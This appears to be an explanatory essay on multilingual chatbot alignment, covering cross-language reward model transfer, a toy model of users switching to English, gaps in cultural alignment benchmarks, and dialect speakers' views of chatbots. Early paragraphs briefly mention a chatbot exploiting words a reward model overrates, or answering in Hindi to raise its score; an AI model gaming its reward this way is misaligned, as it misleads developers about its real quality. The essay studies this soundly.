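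This experiment shows that a chatbot can apply what it learns in one language to others. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model can do the same. They trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve a chatbot in another. They tested summaries in six languages and open-ended conversation in three. For the best language combinations, human judges preferred the improved chatbot to the original in more than 70% of cases.

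A reward model trained on preferences in another language sometimes worked better than one trained on preferences in the language the chatbot was being trained to use. Wu and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can learn to exploit words that a same-language reward model happens to score highly, but seldom produces such words when the reward model comes from another language. English was most often the best source language for the reward model. A Hindi speaker who votes in English may therefore still help improve the chatbot's Hindi.

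But a reward model can only help in a language where it scores answers accurately, and *mR3* (2025) notes that reward models still do worse outside English. *CroCo* (2026) reports that newer reward models outperform earlier ones on a test in 23 languages other than English. It also found that transfer can fail when the languages in the training data don't match. Training with the prompt and rejected answer in one language and the preferred answer in another gave worse results in six of seven languages. None of these studies reports results for Papiamentu.

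A reward model can rank answers well in every language but score them on a different scale in each. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models and AI judges on the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, even though models usually perform worse in languages with less text online. The reward models gave English the lowest average score. So we can't assume that reward models score English higher than other languages, even if many of them score standard English higher than dialect.

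If a reward model gives all Hindi answers higher scores, this has little effect on training that compares Hindi answers only with each other. It matters if the chatbot can choose its language, because it could then raise its score by answering in Hindi when the user wrote in English. It also matters if a company uses one cut-off score for all languages. In a safety test, one reward model let through 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones at the same cut-off.

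### Helpfulness and manners

Suppose the student from Curaçao can't go to her aunt's birthday party and asks a chatbot to write a message. In any language, a helpful message makes clear who it is from and that she can't come to the party. Whether it should ask after the family first, apologise at length or suggest a phone call depends on local manners and on her aunt.

A reward model trained on English votes might learn to prefer messages that are complete, and also ones that are short and direct. If both preferences carry over to Papiamentu, the student will get a message that contains everything it should, but the learned preference for short, direct messages may make it sound cold.

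The transfer experiments mostly measured general helpfulness. Dang and colleagues used a set of test questions whose creators had avoided references to particular cultures or places. Wu and colleagues studied summaries as well as conversation, and they acknowledge that people may judge answers differently across languages when culture matters. These results are good evidence that the ability to write a clear answer transfers, but they don't show whether English preferences about politeness, directness or family also transfer.

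The shift towards American opinions that Ryan and colleagues found is more relevant to norms. However, the survey covered subjects such as politics and religion, and the models chose their answers from a list. A model whose political answers match Americans' can still write a suitably warm message to an aunt.

People can also wrongly attribute a chatbot's habits to its raters. In 2024, a *Guardian* article linked ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to African workers who had helped to train it, because the word was supposedly common in Nigerian business English. Ugwuanyi checked a large collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including Malaysian and Indian English, and Nigeria was not near the top. Raters may still have influenced ChatGPT, but its use of "delve" is weak evidence that they did.

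An experiment could test whether manners learned from English preferences transfer to another language. Researchers would train two copies of a model on English preferences that differ only in whether raters choose direct or indirect refusals. Both copies would then write refusals in Hindi, and Hindi speakers would rate how direct and how helpful they were. If the copy trained to prefer direct refusals was also more direct in Hindi, the norm would have transferred.

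### How a feedback loop could form

If a chatbot works poorly in Papiamentu, more Papiamentu speakers will use English with it. The company then gets fewer Papiamentu chats and ratings, so it has less data for improving the chatbot's Papiamentu. Quality stays low or falls, and even more people switch to English.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) analyses a similar process in systems that developers repeatedly train to make as few errors as possible on average. A minority gets worse results because it counts for little in the average. Some of its members then leave, so it counts for even less. The gap in results can grow this way even if the system was fair at the start. Switching is harder to notice than leaving, because the student remains an active user and only her Papiamentu disappears from the data.

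*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the general case in which a model's predictions change the data that developers later use to retrain it. The paper proves that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles at a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model, but may not settle if the response is strong.

A toy model shows why the strength of the response matters. Let q be the chatbot's quality in a language, from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of its speakers who stay in that language. Nobody stays if quality is below 0.6, everybody stays if it is above 0.8, and in between the share rises in a straight line:

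p = (q − 0.6) ÷ 0.2

The data from those who stay determine quality in the next period:

next q = 0.5 + 0.4p

The 0.5 is the quality the company can achieve without any chats in the language. If quality starts at 0.68, 40% of speakers stay, and quality in the next period is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.66. The table shows two languages whose starting quality differs by only 0.04.

| Period | Starts at 0.68 | Starts at 0.72 |
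|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

All speakers of the first language end up switching, and all speakers of the second stay with theirs. The tipping point is a quality of 0.7. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the two equations combine into next q = 2q − 0.7, which leaves a quality of exactly 0.7 unchanged and doubles any distance from it each period.

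Now suppose the company pays people to write and judge answers in the language, which raises the floor from 0.5 to 0.62. A language stuck at 0.5 rises to 0.62, then 0.66, 0.74, 0.90 and finally the maximum of 1. It no longer gets stuck at the floor, because quality is high enough for some people to stay even with no user data. A floor of 0.55 would lower the tipping point to 0.65, but a language that started below that would still end with everybody switching.

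The payments could be temporary. If the company stopped paying once quality had reached 0.74, user data would still raise quality to 0.9. If it stopped at 0.66, quality would fall back to 0.5.

All of these numbers are invented, and the tipping point depends on how sharply people react. If the share of speakers who stay rises more gradually, from none at a quality of 0.4 to everybody at 1, quality settles at 0.7 wherever it starts, and half the speakers stay. The feedback loop remains, but it no longer drives languages to opposite extremes.

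The toy model also assumes that people notice changes in quality. If habit or outdated beliefs keep them using English, the company may have to tell them about improvements as well as pay for data.

### Does the loop fit the facts?

Some evidence suggests that training on chats in languages other than English improves chatbots. Tülu's developers meant to train an English assistant, but 13.1% of its example conversations were in other languages. More than four-fifths of those came from the ChatGPT conversations in ShareGPT. Tülu improved in most languages on both tests that Ryan and colleagues used. Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six of nine languages on the test that required finding answers in a passage. The two chatbots differed in other ways, so their training examples may not fully explain the contrast.

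If these conversations explain the improvement, people who kept using their own language with ChatGPT helped make a later chatbot better for others. They did this by providing examples for it to imitate, not by voting on answers.

But companies can also improve a chatbot's command of a language without any chats from its speakers. Dang and colleagues translated English prompts into 22 languages with software, had other models write the answers and ranked them with a reward model. Chatbots also learn languages from web pages and books before preference training begins. In the toy model, these sources raise the floor, and a floor above 0.6 removes the low outcome.

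The GPT models' results in Hausa fit this account better than they fit a strong loop. GPT-4 did so badly on OpenAI's science questions in Hausa that few people can have had much reason to use the language with it. A strong loop would have kept quality low, but GPT-4o did far better. Use of languages such as Burmese and Uzbek on ChatGPT is also growing, which counts against a general decline, although new users may account for much of the growth.

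The loop is more plausible for manners and local knowledge, which translated English prompts are unlikely to supply. Dang and colleagues warn that their prompts came disproportionately from Western regions. A chatbot trained on such data could write fluent Papiamentu but fail to turn down an aunt's invitation politely. Whether this leads to a loop depends on how people react. The company loses the student's feedback if she switches to English because the message sounds cold, but gains an example of what was missing if she stays and corrects it.

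For African American English, the problem starts before preference training. Yang found that nine base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots, predicted dialect text less well than standard text with the same meaning. Every family of finished models that Yang tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also reasoned less accurately in dialect. More votes from dialect speakers might help, but companies may also need to include more dialect in the initial training text.

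A company could test for the loop by paying for extra data in a randomly chosen half of the small languages it supports, then stopping after a year. If the loop is strong, more people should keep using those languages with the chatbot, and their chats should keep improving its quality after the payments end. If quality rises only while the company is paying, the extra data helped but user chats added little.

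## What do tests of cross-cultural alignment miss?

A company that offers a chatbot in India may want to know whether the chatbot's answers suit people there. Most cross-cultural alignment tests follow one of three designs, and none closely matches the situation of a Hindi speaker who writes in English and doesn't say where she is from.

### Whom the usual tests represent

Some tests use questions from surveys such as the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and morals. Researchers ask a model the questions in several languages and compare its answers in each language with those of people who speak it. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, then compared the imaginary people's views with real survey results.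 They named no country, because they think users rarely mention their nationality, and assumed instead that a prompt in Danish came from a Dane. The test therefore represents people who write in their own language, and a Dane who writes in English would count as an English speaker.

Other tests keep the questions in English and tell the model which country's point of view to take. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) is a well-known example, and *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) still used only English. Among real users, the closest match is someone who writes in English and adds "I am from India". The design may fit someone from outside the culture even better. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* suggests that a US company hoping to sell in China could tell the model to answer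 as an average person living there.

Local-knowledge tests ask about everyday life, law or history in a particular place, often in questions written by native speakers. According to *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), these tests usually name the place, which indicates which facts apply. The questions spell out every detail, as exam questions do, but a person who lives in Mexico is more likely to ask for "the emergency number" than for "the emergency number in Mexico".

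Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore wrote 44 questions that don't name a place, translated them into 12 languages, and collected the correct answers for 49 countries and regions. When they asked 32 models the questions in languages other than English, half of the responses included the answer for the United States. If the models had no preference for that answer, 26% would have included it, since countries sometimes share an answer. But this test also leaves out people who switch languages. It matches each language only with countries where at least a million people speak it natively, so it doesn't check whether a Korean who asks in English gets the Korean answer.

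| What the model receives | Whom it represents |
|---|---|
| A survey question in Hindi, with no country named | A Hindi speaker who stays in Hindi |
| A survey question in English, with India named | Someone who writes English and states a background, or an outsider asking about India |
| A local-knowledge question that names the place | Someone who spells out the context |
| A question in English, with no country named | A Hindi speaker who has switched, among many others |

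Some tests combine a local language with a named country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) pairs Hindi with India, and English with Britain, Kenya and the United States, so an Indian who writes in English fits none of its groups. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) collected questionnaire answers in English and in local languages. For the models' default answers, its analysis used only English. For answers in the role of a particular culture, it used only local languages, except for Singapore. A difference between the default and role-based answers could therefore come from the language or from the role.

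National survey averages also obscure dialect speakers' views. A US average includes speakers of African American English without showing how their views differ from other Americans', so a model could match the average closely and still suit these speakers badly.

### English with no country named

Researchers give models English questions that don't mention a country, but they usually treat the answers as the model's default rather than as what an Indian user would see. A model can't adapt to the writer's background if the message contains no clue to it. Comparing its answer with Indian values still shows how well the answer suits an Indian who writes this way. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* made this kind of comparison with survey questions in 2023 and found that the answers of five models best matched the values of English-speaking and Protestant European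 countries.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, came close to repeating it with newer models and more realistic requests. He asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts were in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." But he compared the answers to English prompts that named no country with American values only. Comparing the same 30 answers with Indian values would not require running the models again.

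Nigeria was an exception, because English also served as its local language. It had the largest gap of the ten countries. On a five-point scale, the models' advice was 1.85 points more individualist than Nigerians' survey answers, compared with 0.76 across all countries. That figure combines prompts with and without the country's name, and the survey measure is rough. For example, Jeripity Venkata judged advice on arranged marriage against attitudes to divorce.

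In a larger study, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to rate how acceptable 150 everyday behaviours were, such as laughing or flirting in various situations. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. Yet the ratings were not especially close to those of real Americans, who ranked between 4th and 24th closest among 90 societies. An Indian user who writes in English and gives no background might therefore get answers based on a model's inaccurate picture of America.

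Real messages usually contain some clues to the user's background, though. Of the 2026 studies, *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) is closest to the situation of someone who switches. In some of its conversations, the user doesn't name a country but might mention buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French shop, and then ask what temperature a picture shows. When asked, the best model in each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time after one such clue and almost always after two. But the models often still answered in the wrong units, such as Fahrenheit for a French user. Telling them to work out the user's background first largely fixed this in the stronger models.

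Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) call the difference between performance with and without stated context the "explicit-implicit localization gap" in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. A test that names India could miss this gap and make a chatbot look better than it is for people who don't mention where they live. The evidence from Miao and colleagues is limited, because a language model drafted the conversations and because units of measurement are much simpler than values. But it shows that a model can have the relevant facts about a user and not use them.

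### Does the language of the prompt change the answer?

A test that leaves out Hindi or English could miss differences in the advice a model gives in the two languages. The best-known evidence that answers differ by language comes from *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025), in which two models took the same psychological tests in Chinese and English. The models emphasized relationships and context more in Chinese, and the individual and formal logic more in English.

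In one task, the models chose between pairs of circles to show how close a person is to family or colleagues, and in Chinese they chose circles that overlapped more. In another, GPT recommended a slogan for an insurance company, leaning towards one about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your peace of mind" in English. When an English prompt told the models to answer as an average person born and living in China, their answers moved towards the Chinese pattern.

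These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were a GPT-4 preview and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 (Dolan, 2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*). Lu and colleagues ran each test 100 times per language, which gives a precise average for their questions but doesn't show that other questions would give the same result.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, tested eight newer models on more questions and found little effect of language. A few models showed an effect on particular tasks, but none did so consistently. Sun and Wang could not replicate the earlier study exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their questions. They also required the models to justify each answer, which can change the answers. The newer models may be less sensitive to language, or the new procedure may have hidden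 the effect.

Studies of more recent models mostly find small effects that vary in direction. When Jeripity Venkata's prompts named the user's country, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. Eriksson and colleagues found that the models' average errors were between 0.68 and 0.93 with English prompts, and that local-language prompts reduced the errors by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

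*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows how an average can hide differences between countries. Models scored 47.48% for cultural sensitivity in local languages and 47.54% in English. But they scored 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and 1.3 to 4.2 points higher in English for India, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. One possible reason is that much of the detailed writing about non-European societies is in English. Seven countries are too few to establish that pattern, but the results are a reason not to assume that models are always more culturally sensitive in the local language.

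The effects that Jeripity Venkata and Eriksson and colleagues found may also be small because their comparisons named the country in both languages, which already indicated whose norms were relevant. When a user says nothing about her background, the language of her message may be the best clue to it, and changing the language could have a larger effect.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without naming a culture in the prompt. Naming the culture improved the match with human answers more than using the local language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), naming a culture brought models 18.7% closer to American and Chinese values with English prompts and 4.9% closer with Chinese prompts. People who switch to English may therefore lose little if they state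 their background, but few do.

Changing the language of a prompt can also change a chatbot's answers without making them more like those of the language's speakers. RedUSERS's *Los idiomas cambian la personalidad de los chatbots* (2026) describes a study in which five chatbots answered personality questionnaires in English and Mandarin. ChatGPT was more agreeable in English, while Gemini was more conscientious in Mandarin. The Chinese chatbots' profiles were very different from those of Chinese people.

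*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* asked GPT-4o to rate how likely it was to recommend a therapist for a bilingual friend with signs of depression. Its average rating was 81.2 when the key message was in English and 72.3 when it was in Chinese. Whether the friend lived in China or the United States made no significant difference. A Chinese speaker who switched to English might therefore have got different advice about the same friend. The study doesn't show which advice she would have found more suitable, and it tested an older model.

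### Does more text in a language bring a better fit?

A model may represent some populations poorly because it has seen little text in their languages. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, using 94 World Values Survey questions and 21 country-language pairs. They asked each question in the local language, told the model to answer as a citizen of the country, and compared its answer with the survey average. They counted an answer as an error if it was off by at least half of that average.

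The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest websites as for those with the most. The number of websites in a language (on a logarithmic scale) explained 44% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for the older GPT-4-turbo. Kazemi and colleagues think OpenAI may have used material beyond ordinary web pages to improve GPT-4o in other languages. Both models are now out of date.

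The definition of an error may also have influenced these figures. On a ten-point scale, a model's answer of 3 counts as an error if people in a country average 2, but an answer of 5 doesn't if they average 8, even though it is further off. Countries where people tend to choose low numbers could therefore have higher error rates for reasons unrelated to language.

Translation is another problem. Native speakers noticed that the Vietnamese survey asked whether children suffer when a mother "spends too much time working", while the English one asked about a mother who works for pay. The Vietnamese wording is right for comparing a model with Vietnamese people, but it makes Vietnam harder to compare with other countries.

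A correlation across 21 pairs also can't show that a lack of text causes the errors. Eriksson and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026, with smaller errors for more developed societies. Most of this pattern disappeared once they allowed for how unusual each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between situations. Some of the countries in the study by Kazemi and colleagues may likewise have been hard to predict because their answers were unusual.

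Hindi and Swahili didn't fit the general pattern, and Kazemi and colleagues suggest this is because English is widely used in India and Kenya. If so, the model may have learned something about Hindi speakers' values from English text by Indians. But the researchers didn't test the same questions in English for these countries, so their results can't show whether a Hindi speaker would get a better fit by switching to English.

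### How reliable are the scores?

Before attributing a difference between Hindi and English scores to culture, researchers need to know how much the scores vary for trivial reasons. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five models and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

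Asking for reasons or adding a point to the rating scale also changed how the models rated job applicants' cover letters. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. When Khan and colleagues offered it a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. Without that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

Khan and colleagues also found that how closely a model matched a culture on a few dimensions poorly predicted how closely it matched on others, and that telling a model to answer as someone from a given country didn't make it answer much like people there. They don't conclude that such tests are worthless. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent, but *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) also found that scores depend on both the language and how researchers elicit the answers.

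Models do not always fit a culture better as they get better at its language. Rystrøm and colleagues found that the two improved together for Google's Gemma models in all four languages, but for OpenAI's models only in English. In Dutch, the OpenAI models with better language skills fitted Dutch values worse. How consistently a model answered the same question predicted its fit better than its language skills did, so some apparent cultural misfit may be noise in the answers.

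That study tested only six models, none newer than 2024, so it can't establish a general trend. But Mor-Lan and colleagues found US answers in other languages, which supports the same point, since a model can write fluent Spanish and still give the wrong country's emergency number.

### How weighting by use can hide a problem

Even with perfectly reliable scores, a company must decide how to combine them. Suppose a model's answers score 50 out of 100 for fit with Hindi speakers' values when the speakers write in Hindi, and 70 when they write in English. This hypothetical gap is much larger than the one *XL-SafetyBench* found for India.

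Giving the two languages equal weight produces an average of 60. The company might prefer to weight them by use. In the *REALITYTEST* survey, 13% of the Hindi group mainly used AI in Hindi. If the other 87% all used English, the result would be:

0.13 × 50 + 0.87 × 70 = 67.4

| | Equal weights | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60 | 67.4 |
| Hindi improves from 50 to 70 | 70 | 70.0 |
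| English improves from 70 to 73 | 61.5 | 70.0 |

In a score weighted by use, closing the entire gap in Hindi adds only 2.6 points. A three-point improvement in English adds just as much and would probably be easier for a company trying to raise its score.

The score of 67.4 fairly describes what current users get, but so many of them may use English because the model's Hindi is poor. Daepp and Slaughter found English over-represented in places where models handled the main languages badly, although their data can't establish the cause. If poor Hindi drives people away from using the language, it also reduces Hindi's weight in the score. If the share of users who use Hindi fell from 13% to 5%, the score would rise to 69 without any change in the model.

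Equal weights avoid this problem but don't describe what users currently experience. The company could instead report the Hindi score, the English score and the share of people who use each language. Readers could then see that a high overall score depended on people avoiding Hindi.

### A test with the same people in both languages

The English score in this example has to come from English messages written by Hindi speakers, which the usual tests don't include. These messages could come from the experiment suggested earlier for answer quality, in which bilingual people write the same request in both languages as they normally would. The participants would speak Hindi at home, and some would normally use Hindi with chatbots while others would use English. They would choose several real requests, such as how to turn down a relative's invitation, and half the participants would write the Hindi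 versions first.

Translators would then put every answer into the other language, because bilinguals may judge differently in each. The participants and other Hindi–English bilinguals would rate from 0 to 100 how well each answer suited the situation, without knowing which request had produced it. Each person would see a given answer in only one language. The ratings below are invented.

| | Read in Hindi | Read in English |
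|---|---|---|
| Answer to the Hindi request | 50 | 54 |
| Answer to the English request | 62 | 70 |

The fit is 50 for someone who does everything in Hindi and 70 for someone who does everything in English. The table divides this 20-point gap into two parts. Writing the request in English adds 12 points when people read the answers in Hindi and 16 when they read them in English, an average of 14. Reading in English adds 4 points for the answer to the Hindi request and 8 for the answer to the English request, an average of 6. If translation lowers the ratings of both translated answers equally, it doesn't affect these averages.

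A few additions would separate other causes.

| Comparison | What it would identify |
|---|---|
| A person's own English request and a professional translation of their Hindi request | The effect of how they express themselves in English |
| The English request with and without "I live in India" | How much the answer depends on stating a background |
| Ratings by people who usually use Hindi and by people who usually use English | Whether different answers suit the two groups |

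Participants should rate accuracy and clarity separately from cultural fit. Otherwise, they might prefer the English answer just because it is better written. Researchers should also run each request several times and plan their analysis in advance to guard against the instability that Khan and colleagues found.

Some 2026 studies contain parts of this design. Eriksson and colleagues combined four societies with four languages but wrote the prompts themselves. In *PragAlign* (2026), nine Chinese and three Japanese participants judged suggested replies in their own languages, so language and culture changed together. The study recommends shared materials or bilingual judges to separate the two. None of the studies described here had the same people write their own requests in both languages and judge the answers in both.

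A test of bilinguals would still leave out Hindi speakers who know no English. A separate group of them could write requests and rate the answers in Hindi. If their ratings were lower than the bilinguals', the score of 50 would overstate how well the chatbot serves people who can't switch to English.

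## Does choosing standard English show what speakers want?

Hindi speakers who write to a chatbot in English don't necessarily prefer English. They may like using English with a machine, they may prefer Hindi but expect bad answers in it, or they may have come to feel that Hindi doesn't belong on a computer. A company that sees most of its Hindi-speaking users write in English could therefore wrongly conclude that they want English, and stop spending money on Hindi.

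### Taking the choice at face value

Multilingual adults routinely choose among their languages, usually without being asked to justify it. It would be condescending to tell a user who writes to a chatbot in English that she doesn't really want English. She may want to practise, need a formal tone for an email, or want some privacy from the norms of home. For example, a question about contraception can feel less exposed in a language that her parents never use with her.

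People choose languages deliberately in other digital settings. Bush and colleagues cite research in which multilingual people switched languages in web searches to get translations or find specialised material. They also cite research in which people in online chats switched between Cypriot and Standard Greek to present different identities. The students in Curaçao and Aruba reported being at least as comfortable switching languages with a chatbot as with a person, so there is little sign that discomfort kept them using English.

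### Wanting what is available

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms it in response to limited options. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made the idea well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was troubled by how the fox came to this opinion, without tasting the grapes or noticing that being unable to reach them had changed its mind.

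The economist Amartya Sen used a similar idea to criticise measuring welfare by satisfaction. People deprived for a long time often learn to want little, so their contentment can hide how badly off they are. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala and did not protest that women there earned less than men and were never promoted. Nussbaum argued for judging such arrangements by what people can do and be, as well as by what they say they want.

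A chatbot's language matters far less than a fair wage, but the same reasoning applies. A student who has only used software in English and Dutch might come to feel that Papiamentu looks silly on a screen. Her satisfaction with an English chatbot would then be poor evidence that the company had served her well.

Limited options don't always change what people want, though. A student who writes in English only because the chatbot's Papiamentu is bad, or because she wrongly believes it is, still prefers Papiamentu. But if a student has come to dislike seeing Papiamentu on a screen, her preference has probably adapted to her limited options.

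Observers also risk calling any preference they dislike "adaptive". The philosopher Uma Narayan made this objection in 2002 about women who veil, arguing that many knowingly bargain with the constraints they face. Dialect speakers may do the same. Sandoval and colleagues point out that discrimination at school and at work gives Black Americans good reason to be careful about using African American English outside personal settings. Language models have also shown bias against the dialect, so avoiding it with a chatbot can be prudent. Showing that a preference is adaptive requires evidence that the speaker's opinion of her own variety has changed.

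### Do speakers look down on their own variety?

Sociolinguists explain how that could happen through standard language ideology, the "myth" mentioned earlier that one variety is inherently better than the others. Schools and the media teach this belief to everyone, including people who grow up speaking something else. Ugwuanyi quotes a social media user who recalled that many people like him "were flogged for using vernacular in school". Ugwuanyi also draws on, but doesn't test, an argument that training with human feedback leads annotators and users to absorb a system's assumptions about good language.

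Oldenhof and colleagues call the result "linguistic insecurity", which arises when speakers take on society's low opinion of their variety. They also distinguish explicit attitudes, which people form deliberately, from implicit ones, which are automatic. Someone can sincerely support linguistic diversity and still react badly to a nonstandard sentence, so asking people what they think of their dialect may miss part of the effect.

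Speakers can also become less deferential to standard English. *Writing back with AI* (Alhabbash, Al Mohammedi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine bilingual Arab students in the United Arab Emirates about using AI for academic writing. The students said they trusted the AI's authority at first, then grew uncomfortable with its standardised English, and finally accepted its suggestions selectively. However, the researchers set out to study "language decolonization" and chose the nine partly by their answers to a screening survey, so the study may have missed students who remained content with the AI's English.

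Low regard for Papiamentu is a poor explanation for the language choices of students in Curaçao and Aruba. Bush and colleagues describe Papiamentu as the language of all social classes in Curaçao and report that attitudes towards it remain positive. The students may lack practice in using it for study, because secondary schools on both islands teach in Dutch. A student can be proud of Papiamentu and still find it odd to discuss her thesis in it. It is hard to say whether that feeling is a sensible judgement or an adaptation to Dutch schooling, and it may be both.

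### How dialect speakers judge chatbots that use their dialect

Three studies asked speakers of African American English how they felt about language models using it. In most comparisons the speakers favoured standard English, but their reasons varied and the examples of the dialect they saw were often poor.

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three language models rewrite the chatbot's side of 100 machine-written conversations, such as a patient talking to a doctor, in light, medium or heavy dialect. Twelve university students who had grown up with the dialect and still often used it rated the results on five-point scales. The standard English version had the highest average score on every measure, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and in suiting the chatbot's role. Ratings generally fell as the dialect got heavier.

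The results were different when eight students rated spoken versions. The students preferred an African American voice to a standard American one. An African American voice with standard wording did best, beating the standard voice on measures such as ease of communication and similarity to the listener. With light dialect, the African American voice also beat the standard voice on warmth, similarity and how much the raters would want to talk to the chatbot. Heavy dialect again did badly.

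These results are compatible because standard English can be spoken in any accent. The students liked standard wording in a voice that sounded familiar, so they were not rejecting everything associated with Black speakers. This is evidence against a general low regard for their own speech, but they may still have believed that dialect grammar is wrong. Finch and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the preference for standard English may come from long experience with technology that uses it, and could change as people encounter technology that uses other varieties.

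The design also put dialect at a disadvantage. Finch and colleagues rewrote only the chatbot's side, so the raters saw a chatbot using African American English with a person who wrote standard English. The researchers told the models to make heavy dialect difficult for outsiders to understand, and the models did this largely by respelling words to suggest pronunciation. Some raters commented that the chatbots, which were supposed to sound like a middle-aged woman, sounded more like young men. Because there was only one recording for each voice, the students may simply have liked one speaker more than the other.

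*Not Like Us, Hunty* tested a larger group and measured behaviour as well as opinions. Black Americans who used the dialect watched short videos, then answered difficult questions about details such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, an AI agent gave only the beginning of an answer, and participants chose whether to rely on it. One agent used standard English and the other used the dialect.

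The main analysis covered the 399 people who recognised both varieties as intended. They relied on the standard agent 72.0% of the time and on the dialect agent 68.4% of the time, and they trusted the standard agent slightly more. Overall, 70% preferred the standard agent, but the three in ten who preferred the dialect agent are a large minority for a company to ignore.

The agents' wording makes this preference hard to interpret. The standard agent began "I'd be happy to help you with that, I believe it's", while the dialect agent began "I'm wit it, think it's". The dialect version is more casual and drops the offer of help, so the comparison mixes dialect with register and politeness. A fair test would compare equally polite answers in dialect and standard English.

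The study also included people who used queer slang, and they were split about evenly between the slang agent and the standard English one. If people simply wanted machines to keep using standard English, this group should have favoured it too. The researchers suggest that African American English is different because many speakers learn it at home as their first variety, whereas people usually pick up queer slang later. The agents' wording may also matter, because the slang agent typically added a greeting such as "Yasss queen!" to an otherwise standard sentence, while the dialect agent changed the whole sentence.

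Participants gave different reasons for preferring the standard agent. One wrote that the dialect agent sounded as if it didn't know "how to speak proper English", which is a clear example of standard language ideology. Another disliked the idea of AI using the dialect, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. That person may value the dialect and want to protect it. Participants called the dialect improper in only 1.6% of comments, but mentioned that the standard agent was easy to understand in 15.6%. People may hesitate to criticise their own dialect in a survey, so the 1.6% figure could be too low.

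Sandoval and colleagues asked when a model should use African American English. They gave 104 Black Americans several situations and five possible answers: always use standard English, always use African American English, detect the user's variety, let the user choose, or no preference. Most participants chose either standard English or the option to switch. They favoured standard English for completing emails and were more open to automatic detection in text messages.

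This pattern suggests that people were judging each situation, which supports the view that their choices reflect what they want. But people influenced by standard language ideology would give much the same answers, since under that ideology dialect is acceptable among friends but not at work. People can also vote for having an option they never intend to use.

A separate group of 228 Black Americans rated passages that began with a real interview or tweet. A person or a language model had written the ending, and the raters didn't know which. The table shows their average agreement with two statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

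| Statement about the ending | Person | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview: contains features of African American English | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Tweet: contains features of African American English | −0.57 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Interview: sounds like someone mocking Black speech | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| Tweet: sounds like someone mocking Black speech | −0.79 | −0.57 | 0.14 | −0.20 |

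On average, raters didn't think the models were mocking anyone, though they found Llama's tweets slightly mocking. Sandoval and colleagues take this as good news for people who want dialect from a chatbot. But the raters also thought the models' text contained more dialect than real speakers' words did. So a person who dislikes a chatbot's African American English may be objecting to an exaggerated version of it. All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

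### Being understood, being answered and being imitated

A speaker may want a chatbot to understand her variety, to answer in it, and not to imitate her, but she may also want any one of these without the others. For example, she might type "My landlord be coming in without knocking. Can he do that?" and expect a correct answer, but want it in standard English so that she can forward it to the landlord.

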